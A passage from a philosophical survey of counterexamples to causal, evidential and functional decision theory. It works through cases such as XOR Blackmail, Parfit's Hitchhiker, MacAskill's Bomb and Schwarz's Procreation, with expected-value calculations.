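Williamson and Sandgren (2021) argue in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that the fault lies in the usual account of what would have happened otherwise, which CDT can do without. They want CDT to treat the laws like anything else outside the scientist's control. It would then compare endorsing L with denying it, both given that L is true and given that L is false, and weight the results by her credences. If she is 99% confident in L, endorsing it is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01.

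They offer two ways to get this result. One is to allow impossible worlds. When we ask what would happen if the scientist denied L, we consider a situation in which she denies it while the past and the laws are as they actually are. This situation is impossible if the past and the laws determine that she endorses L, but we can still reason about it as long as the impossibility doesn't spread beyond her choice. People do this without noticing when they say that a cup would have broken if they had dropped it. They don't suppose that the laws of physics or the early universe would have been different.

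The other way uses only possible worlds. It takes the scientist to be making a claim about the actual world. If she had acted differently, the laws might have been different in that situation, but that wouldn't have changed which laws actually hold. So if L is actually true, denying it would still have been a mistake. This reading is natural because physicists want to know the laws of the universe they live in. Williamson and Sandgren argue that if the scientist were instead betting on whatever laws would have held had she acted differently, her decision wouldn't be coherent.

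A third option is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, as Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman do. But the same problem then arises for claims about the past. Suppose the scientist is writing about whether the universe was once in a certain state, instead of about the laws. She is almost certain that it was, and certain of determinism. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, CDT permits her to deny that the universe was in that state, by the same reasoning as before.

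Williamson and Sandgren's proposal accounts for the intuition about the scientist. Under this proposal, she should endorse whichever view she finds more probable, and for the right reason. This also supports some of Gallow's optimism about CDT. The intuition that someone who wants to speak the truth should say what she believes is as elementary as any in this debate.

But the proposal doesn't help Suzie. If the laws and the past both stay fixed whatever she does, then so does P, and raising her hand still causally dominates lowering it. Williamson and Sandgren admit that they may seem to have taken CDT "out of the frying pan and into the fire". They also describe a version of the scientist's case in which a physicist friend tells her that, if L is true, it determines that she won't endorse it. Under law-abiding CDT, she should still endorse L, because she is confident that it is true. But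 she now knows that if she endorses L, then L is false. They accept that both cases are counterexamples to standard CDT, even with the laws held fixed.

For these cases Sandgren and Williamson rely on their earlier proposal, Selective Causal Decision Theory, which excludes any outcome that the agent knows would break the actual laws. Suzie knows that she can't lawfully win $10 by raising her hand or lose $10 by lowering it. Without those outcomes, raising her hand is worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1, so she should lower it. Sandgren and Williamson insist that this is still a causal theory. It excludes the outcomes because trying to bring them about is futile, not because her act would be evidence against them.

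The theory's advice is less definite if Suzie has any doubt about the laws. Suppose she is only 99% confident that winning by raising her hand would break them. If she may ignore an outcome only when it is certain to break the laws, she must consider all four outcomes again, and the theory recommends raising her hand. It would be surprising if that small doubt made raising her hand rational, since she would still have about a 99% chance of losing $1 and a 1% chance of winning $10. If she may also ignore an outcome that is sufficiently likely to break the laws, the theory needs a cut-off for that probability, and any cut-off will look arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson discuss both options without choosing between them and say they have no firm intuition about the case.

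Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that determinism creates a dilemma for causal decision theorists. They would like to say that someone who is confident in a deterministic theory, and cares only about speaking the truth, must say that the theory is true. They would also like to say that someone must take two boxes whenever doing so causally dominates taking one. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by treating laws as a kind of predictor and by using the fact that CDT's evaluation of an act can depend on how confident the agent is that she will do it. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that Selective CDT deals well with Ahmed's examples but questions whether it can recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

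Applying the selective approach to Death shows why this might be difficult. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether an agent should also ignore outcomes that an infallible oracle has ruled out. If she should, the traveller can ignore outcomes in which Death goes to the wrong place. She would then keep her dollar in Damascus, buy Rhinehart's coin and climb Olympus, just as the critics recommend. But by the same reasoning, she would take only one box from a predictor who could never be wrong. The approach also would not help the buyer of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes, because a seller who is right only 75% of the time doesn't rule out any outcomes.

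## Counterexamples to evidential decision theory

EDT gives the intuitive verdict in most of the counterexamples to CDT. Under EDT, Death's traveller buys the random coin and climbs Olympus, Suzie lowers her hand, and Paul leaves the button alone. But both theories could be false, as Egan believes, so evidence against CDT isn't necessarily evidence for EDT. *Egan and Agents*, a reply to him, treats this as a dilemma, with each theory failing in a different family of cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that EDT gets the traveller's choices right for the wrong reason. Climbing Olympus is good evidence that Death will be there, and under EDT that evidence would count just as much if the correlation were spurious.

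### Managing the news

Lewis complained that EDT endorses "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". The proverbial ostrich buries its head and stops seeing the danger, which is still there. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) makes the charge more exact by separating the facts that an act can influence from those it can't. Under EDT, an act can gain value by bringing about something good or by indicating that something good was already there, and Lewis objects to the second.

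Managing the news is sometimes sensible. *Can you control the past*, an essay fairly sympathetic to EDT, gives the example of working harder in order to get good news about a promotion. Managing the news about things you can't influence is quite hard. Someone who thinks her candidate probably lost yesterday's election won't become more hopeful by scribbling a false headline on the newspaper, because she will know that she wrote it, so EDT doesn't recommend doing it. If EDT goes wrong, it does so only when an act is still evidence about a settled fact after the agent takes into account everything else she knows.

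Newcomb's problem can supply such evidence, but Isaacs and Levinstein think it is a poor test of Lewis's charge because the right answer is controversial and FDT, which gives no weight to mere news, also recommends taking one box. A better test would be a case where only EDT recommends something foolish.

### The tickle defence

Many philosophers thought the Smoking Lesion was such a case, since CDT and FDT both recommend smoking and EDT seems to recommend refraining. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking too. His argument, known as the tickle defence, runs roughly as follows:

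1. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to smoke.
2. The agent can feel whether she has this desire. If she does, that "tickle" is already bad news about her arteries.
3. Among people with the desire, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain.
4. So once she has noticed the desire, smoking tells her nothing further about the lesion.

EDT then values smoking at $1,000 more than refraining, just as CDT does. The defence also seems to work for more realistic cases. In one, from the philosopher Huw Price, a chocolate lover learns that chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but that the bodily state preceding a migraine makes people eat it. His craving is already evidence that a migraine is coming, and eating the chocolate gives him no further evidence.

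The defence requires the agent to be aware of whatever is influencing her choice. If the lesion changed what she valued without her noticing, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion, and an EDT agent would still refrain. *Can you control the past* cites Paul Christiano, who finds this acceptable because any decision procedure can lead to a bad-looking choice when the agent lacks a critical fact. But CDT and FDT agents smoke even when they lack the same fact.

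The defence may also remove EDT's reason for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on beliefs and desires that the agent can detect in herself, she can infer from them what it predicted. Taking one box then gives her no further evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends taking both. The more widely the defence applies, the less EDT differs from CDT, which is awkward for anyone who prefers EDT because it recommends one-boxing.

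Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT has a good answer to the Smoking Lesion. The tickle defence fails there only if the agent doesn't know her own desires, which is part of why they call the problem confused. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, but they still think EDT is mistaken, so they look for cases in which self-knowledge doesn't help EDT.

### Cosmic rays and baseball

In the Cosmic Ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray has probably struck her, and she can expect to lose $900 overall. An EDT agent would therefore take the $1, and her belief would remain accurate because she would take the $100 only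 when a ray made her do so. CDT and FDT agents would ignore the correlation between being struck and taking the $100, and would take it.

This is a defect in EDT, but it depends on a strange prior belief. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, EDT recommends the $1 only to someone who is already more than 99.999% sure she will take it. An evidentialist can say that no one who is offered $100 should start out with that belief.

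A case by Arntzenius has a different weakness. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, so betting on the Yankees gains $0.70 on average and betting on the Red Sox loses $0.70. Before each bet, an oracle tells the bettor whether she will win it. The Red Sox bet pays more if she will win and costs less if she will lose, so EDT seems to recommend betting on the Red Sox every time. *Can you control the past* objects that her reasoning would never settle on a bet. If she knows that she will lose and is about to bet on the Red Sox, she can infer that the Yankees will win, so she should bet on them instead.

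### XOR Blackmail

XOR Blackmail avoids both weaknesses. "XOR" is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, known to be accurate and honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. The letter states that she has received it because exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. The predictor sends the letter only if that statement is true. (Yudkowsky, in *Termite dilemma*, objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender doesn't threaten to do anything.)

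What happens to the owner depends on how she responds to such letters and on whether she has termites:

| | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She pays if she gets the letter | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| She refuses if she gets the letter | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

Suppose she has received the letter and the predictor is infallible. Her credence that she has termites is then 0 conditional on paying and 1 conditional on refusing. Under EDT, paying is therefore worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she pays.

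A CDT agent reasons that paying can't affect whether she has termites. If her credence that she has them is t, paying is worth −$1,000,000t − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000t, so she refuses.

An FDT agent also refuses, but she doesn't treat the letter as fixed, because whether the predictor sends it depends on her decision procedure. The termites do not. Suppose that 1% of houses like hers have them:

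- her procedure outputs "pay": 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−$1,000) = −$10,990
- her procedure outputs "refuse": 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.99 × $0 = −$10,000

(Levinstein and Soares charge her the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which would make the first figure −$11,000. The comparison comes out the same way.)

An owner's willingness to pay affects who gets letters, but not who has termites. If 1,000 owners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, with ten infested houses in each group, the predictor can collect $990,000 from the first group by writing to the 990 owners without termites. In the second group, he can write truthfully only to the ten with termites, and *Termite dilemma* describes their letter as a free warning.

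The tickle defence doesn't help. The owner may know all her desires and even that she is going to pay, but the letter still guarantees that she will pay or has termites, but not both. So when she supposes that she refuses, she must suppose that she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say that requiring her choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either, since paying still looks best to her when she is sure she will pay. She is safe only if she is certain that she won't pay, because EDT then can't evaluate paying. But a decision theory should help her find the right act, and here someone would have to find it for her before she could use the theory safely.

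### Paying for false alarms

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR Blackmail counts against EDT, but they wanted a case without an exotic predictor. In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. The light has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red if the coin landed heads, and the reverse if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

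If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 90%. If he does pay, it is somewhat lower, because he probably also paid in any earlier round with a red light, and that payment may have caused this one. Suppose that 100 captives get heads and 100 get tails. If they never pay, they see 20 red lights after heads and 180 after tails, so 90% of red lights precede torture. If they always pay, they see 29 after heads and 189 after tails, and the figure falls to about 87%. If John cares enough about that difference, he should pay according to EDT. But the captors torture 100 people whether or not the captives pay. Paying only adds red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture.

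These figures assume a disputed view about what someone should believe when they don't know which round it is. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore add a second coin that makes one flash bright and the other dim, and argue that every major view then gives the same figures. They also suggest replacing the memory loss with a twin who is sure to make the same choice as John.

### What an evidentialist can reply

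One reply is that the owner should pay once she has the letter, because she will certainly find no termites if she pays and will certainly find them if she refuses. In the example, owners who get the letter lose $1,000 if they pay and $1,000,000 if they refuse. *Can you control the past* counts among EDT's attractions that it evaluates an act by the utility one should actually expect if one does it. Levinstein and Soares admit that some readers will be tempted to pay.

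But payers do better in this comparison only because the predictor picks payers who don't have termites and refusers who do. Refusers do better when we count everyone who might have received a letter. John can't give the same reply, because people who pay for a rigged light are no less likely to be tortured.

The same essay describes a variant in which paying seems more sensible. Everyone faces the predictor equally often, whether or not they pay, and the predictor gives termites to the people who don't. The owner still chooses too late to change anything, but an EDT agent pays and stays free of termites, while a CDT agent refuses and gets them every year. This variant is much closer to Newcomb's problem than the original is, and it suggests that paying in XOR Blackmail seems wrong because it attracts letters without preventing termites. Even so, the essay calls the original case "pretty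 solidly damning" for EDT.

An evidentialist can also point out that EDT recommends committing in advance to refuse, if the owner foresees the problem and can bind herself. Before any letter comes, this commitment is no evidence of termites, and with the figures above it saves her $990 on average. But this doesn't help an owner who first hears of the predictor when she opens the letter. One could revise the theory so that she should follow the plan she would have chosen beforehand, but it would then no longer be EDT.

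*Egan and Agents* proposes a smaller revision. Before relying on the evidence her acts would give her, an agent should ask, for each way the settled facts might be, whether that evidence would mislead her. If the owner has termites, imagining that she pays will wrongly reassure her, and if she has none, imagining that she refuses will wrongly alarm her. When an agent can know in advance that the evidence would mislead her either way, she should use the same credences for both acts, and the owner would then refuse. The revision is meant to preserve EDT's verdict in Psychopath Button, where the evidence concerns what pressing the button would cause. It may succeed, but it relies on CDT's idea that some facts should be held fixed.

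The last reply, which has some merit, is that realistic cases of this kind are rare. The predictor doesn't have to be infallible: if she is right 99% of the time and 1% of houses have termites, refusing still raises the owner's credence in termites to 50%, while paying lowers it to about 0.01%. But if the predictor relies on traits that the owner can recognise in herself, the tickle defence applies again, because the owner can already infer from those traits what the predictor expected. EDT therefore seems to go wrong only when the predictor knows more about the agent than she does, or in cases as unusual as John's erased memory, though rarity is no better a defence of EDT than it is of CDT.

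### Whether the intuition is elementary

Paying the predictor breaks Egan's rule against choosing what you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, because its only effect is to cost the owner $1,000. But refusing breaks an equally simple rule, that you shouldn't choose an option if you know you will be worse off if you choose it. In Psychopath Button, the two rules agree. If Paul presses, he should expect pressing to kill him, and he should expect to end up worse off than if he refrains. The rules also agree about the boxes that Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller offers. Condemning payment in XOR Blackmail requires preferring the first rule to the second, which comes close to siding with CDT.

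An FDT agent has a reason to prefer it here and not in Death on Olympus, since Death's location depends on her decision procedure and the presence of termites does not. But this reason comes from FDT itself. Levinstein and Soares hope that the temptation to pay will fade once readers have seen FDT's treatment of the case, so they can't also count the resulting intuition as independent support for FDT. The judgement about John is more basic, because it requires only the thought that extra false alarms don't make anyone safer. People can test that thought in ordinary life, though few have practice with anything like the rest of his situation.

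The intuitions against EDT are therefore somewhat less elementary than the best ones against CDT. But evidentialists can less easily dispute what their theory requires. Joyce can deny that CDT requires Paul to press the button, but EDT in its usual form clearly requires the owner to pay. Anyone who is 80% confident that paying is irrational can be at most about 20% confident in that form of EDT, however badly CDT does in other cases.

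## Counterexamples to functional decision theory

FDT agents avoid many of the mistakes that critics attribute to CDT and EDT. They stay in Damascus and save their dollar, and they don't pay the predictor who writes about termites. But FDT must also pass the test its rivals faced, of never prescribing a plainly irrational act. Critics have mostly looked for such acts in cases where the agent can see what a predictor has done. An FDT agent doesn't treat an observation as fixed if it depends on her decision procedure, so she sometimes chooses an act because agents who choose it seldom see what she is seeing.

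### Paying for something one already has

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she reaches the city?

Under CDT she shouldn't pay, because she is already safe and paying would only cost her $1,000. The answer is the same under EDT, since she knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she is poorer. An FDT agent pays, but an agent who can foresee that she will follow CDT or EDT can't honestly promise to, so the driver will probably leave her behind.

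The Transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing box B full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent sees that both boxes are full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000, while FDT recommends taking only box B, for $1,000,000.

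The two cases have the same structure:

| | Parfit's Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent already has | her life, worth $1,000,000 | a visible $1,000,000 |
| Why she has it | the driver expected her to pay | the predictor expected her to leave box A |
| What she can keep or give up | $1,000 in the bank | $1,000 in box A |

To evaluate her options in the Transparent Newcomb problem, an FDT agent sets the output that her procedure returns when she sees a full box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent would take both boxes on finding B empty, the values are:

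- leaving the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If the driver is equally likely to misjudge honest and dishonest passengers, paying her is worth −$10,990 and not paying is worth −$990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint part of the second sum, but these figures follow from their assumptions.) Adding $1,001,000 to each gives the figures for the boxes, so FDT favors paying exactly as strongly as it favors taking one box.

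According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people think it is rational to take both visible boxes, so FDT's verdict needs some defence. They argue that a CDT or EDT agent with advance warning would bind herself to leave the $1,000, and that it should be rational to act as she would have bound herself to act. They also argue that a rational agent should never expect learning something to make her worse off. But an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold here, because if she couldn't see into B, she would take one box and could expect $990,000 instead of $11,000.

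Neither argument is decisive against CDT. As in the original problem, a causal decision theorist can recommend committing before the prediction to leave the $1,000, without recommending leaving it afterwards. She also has no use for the blindfold, since she would take both boxes while wearing it. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on the claim that FDT agents end up with more utility.

### Refusing blackmail

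In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the only way to stop it is for the agent to send her $1,000 within 24 hours. Because the blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then learns by letter that the program is running.

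CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because if her decision procedure returns "refuse" on receiving the letter, a perfect predictor will never run the program, and she loses nothing.

The result is more surprising when the blackmailer can make mistakes. Let e be the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she always blackmails people who would pay, so:

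- paying costs $1,000
- refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average

Paying and refusing cost the same on average when the chance of error, e, is 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after the letter has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but by their own payoffs refusing would then cost only $110, so she would still refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

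Suppose the blackmailer's chance of error is 0.09% and there are 10,000 people who would refuse to pay. Nine of them receive letters, and together they lose $9 million, while 10,000 people who would pay lose $10 million. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she could save herself $999,000 by paying.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the demand as small as $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but this victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. A commenter objected that FDT takes the size of the demand into account, and it does. If exposure would cost $1,000,000,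 an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the chance of the blackmailer targeting someone who would refuse is below one in a million. Schwarz agrees, but his example only requires a blackmailer who is that reliable.

Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Blackmail may also be a poor test because people have other reasons for refusing to give in. He points out that someone with enough pride might prefer ruin to submission, and CDT would then recommend refusing.

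### A bomb in plain view

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

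CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, but FDT doesn't. Suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note, and that burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. If the agent's procedure returns "Left", there is one chance in a trillion trillion that she will find a bomb there, so her average loss is D divided by a trillion trillion. If it returns "Right", she will almost certainly lose $100. FDT therefore recommends Left unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Someone who disliked death that much would hardly be able to cross a road, because of the small risk of being killed. An FDT agent with more ordinary preferences takes Left and burns to death, even though she can see the bomb there.

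This violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most utility. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, since such an agent doesn't need to calculate expected utility. He says a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well if someone objects that nobody should be completely certain about what is in a box.

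The intuition that one should take Right in Bomb is about as basic as intuitions about decisions get. Taking Left violates both the rule against causing what one expects to be the worse outcome and the rule against choosing an option if one will be worse off for choosing it, whereas these rules conflict in XOR Blackmail. The ambiguity in "expect" that helps CDT with Psychopath Button doesn't arise in Bomb, because the agent believes throughout that taking Left would kill her.

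A defender of FDT might instead question whether it prescribes Left. One commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that he doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she will take Left because it is free. If the real agent then sees a bomb, she knows that the predictor made a mistake. The prediction didn't depend on how she would respond to a bomb, so FDT recommends Right in that case.

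The same detail explains why an FDT agent can't always follow the sensible-looking rule "take Left unless there is a bomb in it". If the simulated agent sees a bomb, she will take Right under this rule. The predictor will then almost certainly plant a bomb, and following the rule will cost $100. So MacAskill needs to add that the simulation includes a bomb, which is easy to do. FDT then clearly prescribes Left.

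### Whether it matters that the case is rare

Agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb in it. Abram Demski, who has worked on theories like FDT, argues in comments on MacAskill's draft that this makes taking Left reasonable. He thinks that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they can expect to do given that account. By this standard, taking Left is an excellent policy. Demski compares objecting that it goes badly when there is a bomb to objecting to a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favor because the gambler happened to lose. Another commenter compares the objection to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

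MacAskill worries that this standard would make agents ignore what they learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tried both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado seems the better choice by your original probabilities, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that his standard evaluates a response to each thing you might learn, and choosing hummus on learning that you prefer it is a better response than choosing avocado. This answers MacAskill's example, where FDT and ordinary updating agree. They differ only when what you learn depends on how you would respond to it.

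The gambler and the passengers are less helpful comparisons, because they have no decision left to make. The agent facing the bomb can still pay $100 and live, so she is more like a gambler who can withdraw her stake after seeing the dice. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 29 June 2026, makes this objection. It grants that being disposed to take Left is beneficial, but denies that this makes taking Left rational for someone who already knows where the bomb is. The rarity of her situation doesn't matter to her.

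The commenter who mentioned the plane has a better example. A reliable predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin that would win her $2 or lose her $1. If she wins, he will pay her only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. She loses. According to Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar, since paying gains her nothing. But people who pay when they lose make $0.50 on average from such bets, while people who would refuse to pay make nothing.

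Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay the driver, because by the time she reaches the city she knows exactly what each option would yield. Anyone who thinks she should pay has to reject the principle or restrict it. This is a serious problem for the principle, but MacAskill's counterexample doesn't depend on the principle. Taking Left could be irrational even if Guaranteed Payoffs has exceptions, just as pressing the psychopath button could be irrational even if we can't state a correct rule that forbids it.

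There are also cases in which FDT recommends a terrible act that its followers would often have to perform. In an example from *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, they would cut off their own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes only those he expects to do it. Suppose that waking up is worth 1,000 to the agent and that losing a leg costs her 300. Then, under FDT:

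- cutting off her leg is worth 0.999 × 700 = 699.3
- keeping it is worth 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

An FDT agent who has been awake for thirty years therefore cuts off her leg. The predictor wakes 999 out of every 1,000 agents who would do this, so nearly all of them end up having to. A defender of FDT can't dismiss the case as one that FDT agents rarely face, and has to say that cutting off the leg is rational.

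Some defenders object to the phrase "for no benefit", since agents with this disposition benefit by waking up. The essay replies that someone deciding whether to cut off her leg is already awake, and knows that cutting it off won't change whether she woke up. A commenter complained that this reply assumes CDT, and that the same reasoning would support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But EDT also recommends keeping the leg, and it recommends taking one box when the agent can't see inside it. So a one-boxer can accept the reply if they think it matters whether the agent already knows what the predictor has done.

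### Agents who might be simulations

Another defence is that the agent facing the bomb doesn't know whether she is real. She might be the predictor's simulation, in which case choosing Left would keep the bomb out of the real agent's box and save her $100. A commenter quoted in the discussion under *On Functional Decision Theory* argues similarly that whoever is deciding whether to pay a blackmailer might be a merely hypothetical version of the victim, and that his decision settles whether he is. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

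*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives two further replies. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. Second, if decision theory assumes that agents are self-interested, a simulated agent has no reason to care about the real one. One reader responded that if the agent can tell she is conscious and her simulation can't, this difference might affect their choices and make the simulation a bad predictor. The reader also claimed not to be selfish in that way and to want the person outside any simulation to be happy too.

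The second response seems reasonable for people who feel that way, but it doesn't help with people who don't. A commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that such a person should take Right when facing the bomb. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. The commenter makes this point about updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT in which the agent values whole histories of the world without regard to which person in them she is. Most humans care about themselves in particular, which an agent with that utility function can't do.

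Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. The commenter agreed, but answered that without that commitment it would be rational for her to take Right, and admitted to having no answer to that. This is quite a large concession, because FDT is meant to give people the benefits of commitments they never made.

Uncertainty about being a simulation also doesn't favour FDT over CDT, because CDT can take it into account too. Neal uses this uncertainty to argue that CDT sometimes recommends one-boxing. If it also explains why Left is attractive, we may not need FDT to do so.

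### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, FDT recommends something that seems bad for the agent. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there would be a significant chance that the man would never have been born. He would much rather exist and be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children.

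Suppose he values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and not existing at 0, and has credence 0.5 that his father followed FDT in the same situation. Under FDT, procreating is worth 60 and not procreating is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Under CDT, procreating is worth 60 and not procreating is worth 100, because he already exists whatever he chooses.

Several commenters argued that the case is incoherent. If the father had children because his own existence depended on it, then so did the grandfather, and so on back through the generations. But some ancestor's existence must not have depended on an FDT agent's choice. That ancestor would have had no reason to procreate, and the family would have ended with him. Schwarz answers that he never said the father faced the same choice, only that the son has reason to believe it. That seems to be enough, since what FDT recommends depends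 on what the agent believes. But this answer limits the force of the case, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior only in dilemmas where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

Another commenter objected that it is unfair to compare CDT and FDT agents here, since not having children leads to a happy life for the CDT agent and to no life for the FDT agent. But this describes the options as FDT evaluates them. Suppose two brothers have the same father and the same beliefs about him, but one follows CDT, has no children and is happy, while the other follows FDT, has children and is miserable. Both brothers exist, and the second could have been as happy as the first by not having children.

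Procreation is less striking than Bomb, partly because people have children for many other reasons and partly because it is hard to know how to value not existing. But it shows that FDT can recommend a large sacrifice to secure something the agent can't lose, even when nobody is trying to predict him.

### Suppositions about impossible situations

When an FDT agent sees the bomb and considers taking Left, she supposes that her procedure returns "Left" and that there is therefore almost certainly no bomb. If her procedure actually returns "Right", she is supposing something logically impossible. Critics find this an odd way to decide, since she can see the bomb in front of her.

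Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem. They imagine asking a CDT agent, who has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor, what would have happened if he had taken only one. He answers that he would have got nothing, so he is imagining that the perfect predictor would have been wrong about his choice. They add that he imagines his act changing while the output of his decision procedure stays the same, which they consider impossible.

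Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. When a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if she took one box, she can suppose that her decision procedure returned "one box" and that the predictor got it wrong. This supposition is not contradictory, even if the predictor is never in fact wrong. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* endorses this answer.

The answer is harder to defend if determinism is true, because one way to rescue CDT in the case of the scientist and the laws of nature is to allow impossible worlds. Demski argued more broadly that CDT needs counterlogicals because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument.

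Even if CDT sometimes relies on impossible suppositions, this doesn't help FDT much with Bomb. It would show that FDT's method is no stranger than CDT's, but not that FDT's verdict is right. To decide against Left, the agent only has to imagine paying $100 and walking away, and then imagine setting off a bomb she can see.

### How the prediction is made

A different kind of counterexample relies on FDT's sensitivity to how a predictor works. In MacAskill's version of Newcomb's problem, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at the agent's nationality. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does when a predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was simulating anyone. Several commenters accepted taking both boxes, because leaving $1,000 behind doesn't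 change the agent's nationality. This seems right and is consistent with FDT's treatment of the Smoking Lesion.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes the objection harder to answer by comparing two predictors who always agree. A certain gene is 99.9% correlated with taking both boxes. One predictor checks whether the agent has the gene, and puts $3,000 in the first box if she doesn't. The other runs a simulation of the agent, and puts $3,000 there if the simulation takes one box. The simulation is also 99.9% accurate, and is wrong in exactly the same cases as the gene. The second box always contains $1,000. According to the essay, FDT recommends taking both boxes from the predictor who checks the gene and one box from the predictor who runs the simulation. This seems arbitrary if they always put the same amount of money in the box. If both sent in their predictions and the first to arrive determined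 what went into the box, it surely wouldn't matter whose arrived first.

A reader replied that FDT recommends taking both boxes in each case. The reader argued that if the simulation goes wrong exactly where the gene does, its result depends on the gene and not on the agent's decision procedure, so she can't affect it by choosing differently. Whether this is correct depends on what "always agree" means. If the simulation and the gene would agree however the agent's procedure turned out, the reader is right, and FDT treats them alike. If they only agree in every actual case, the simulation might have given a different result had her procedure been different, and FDT treats them differently.

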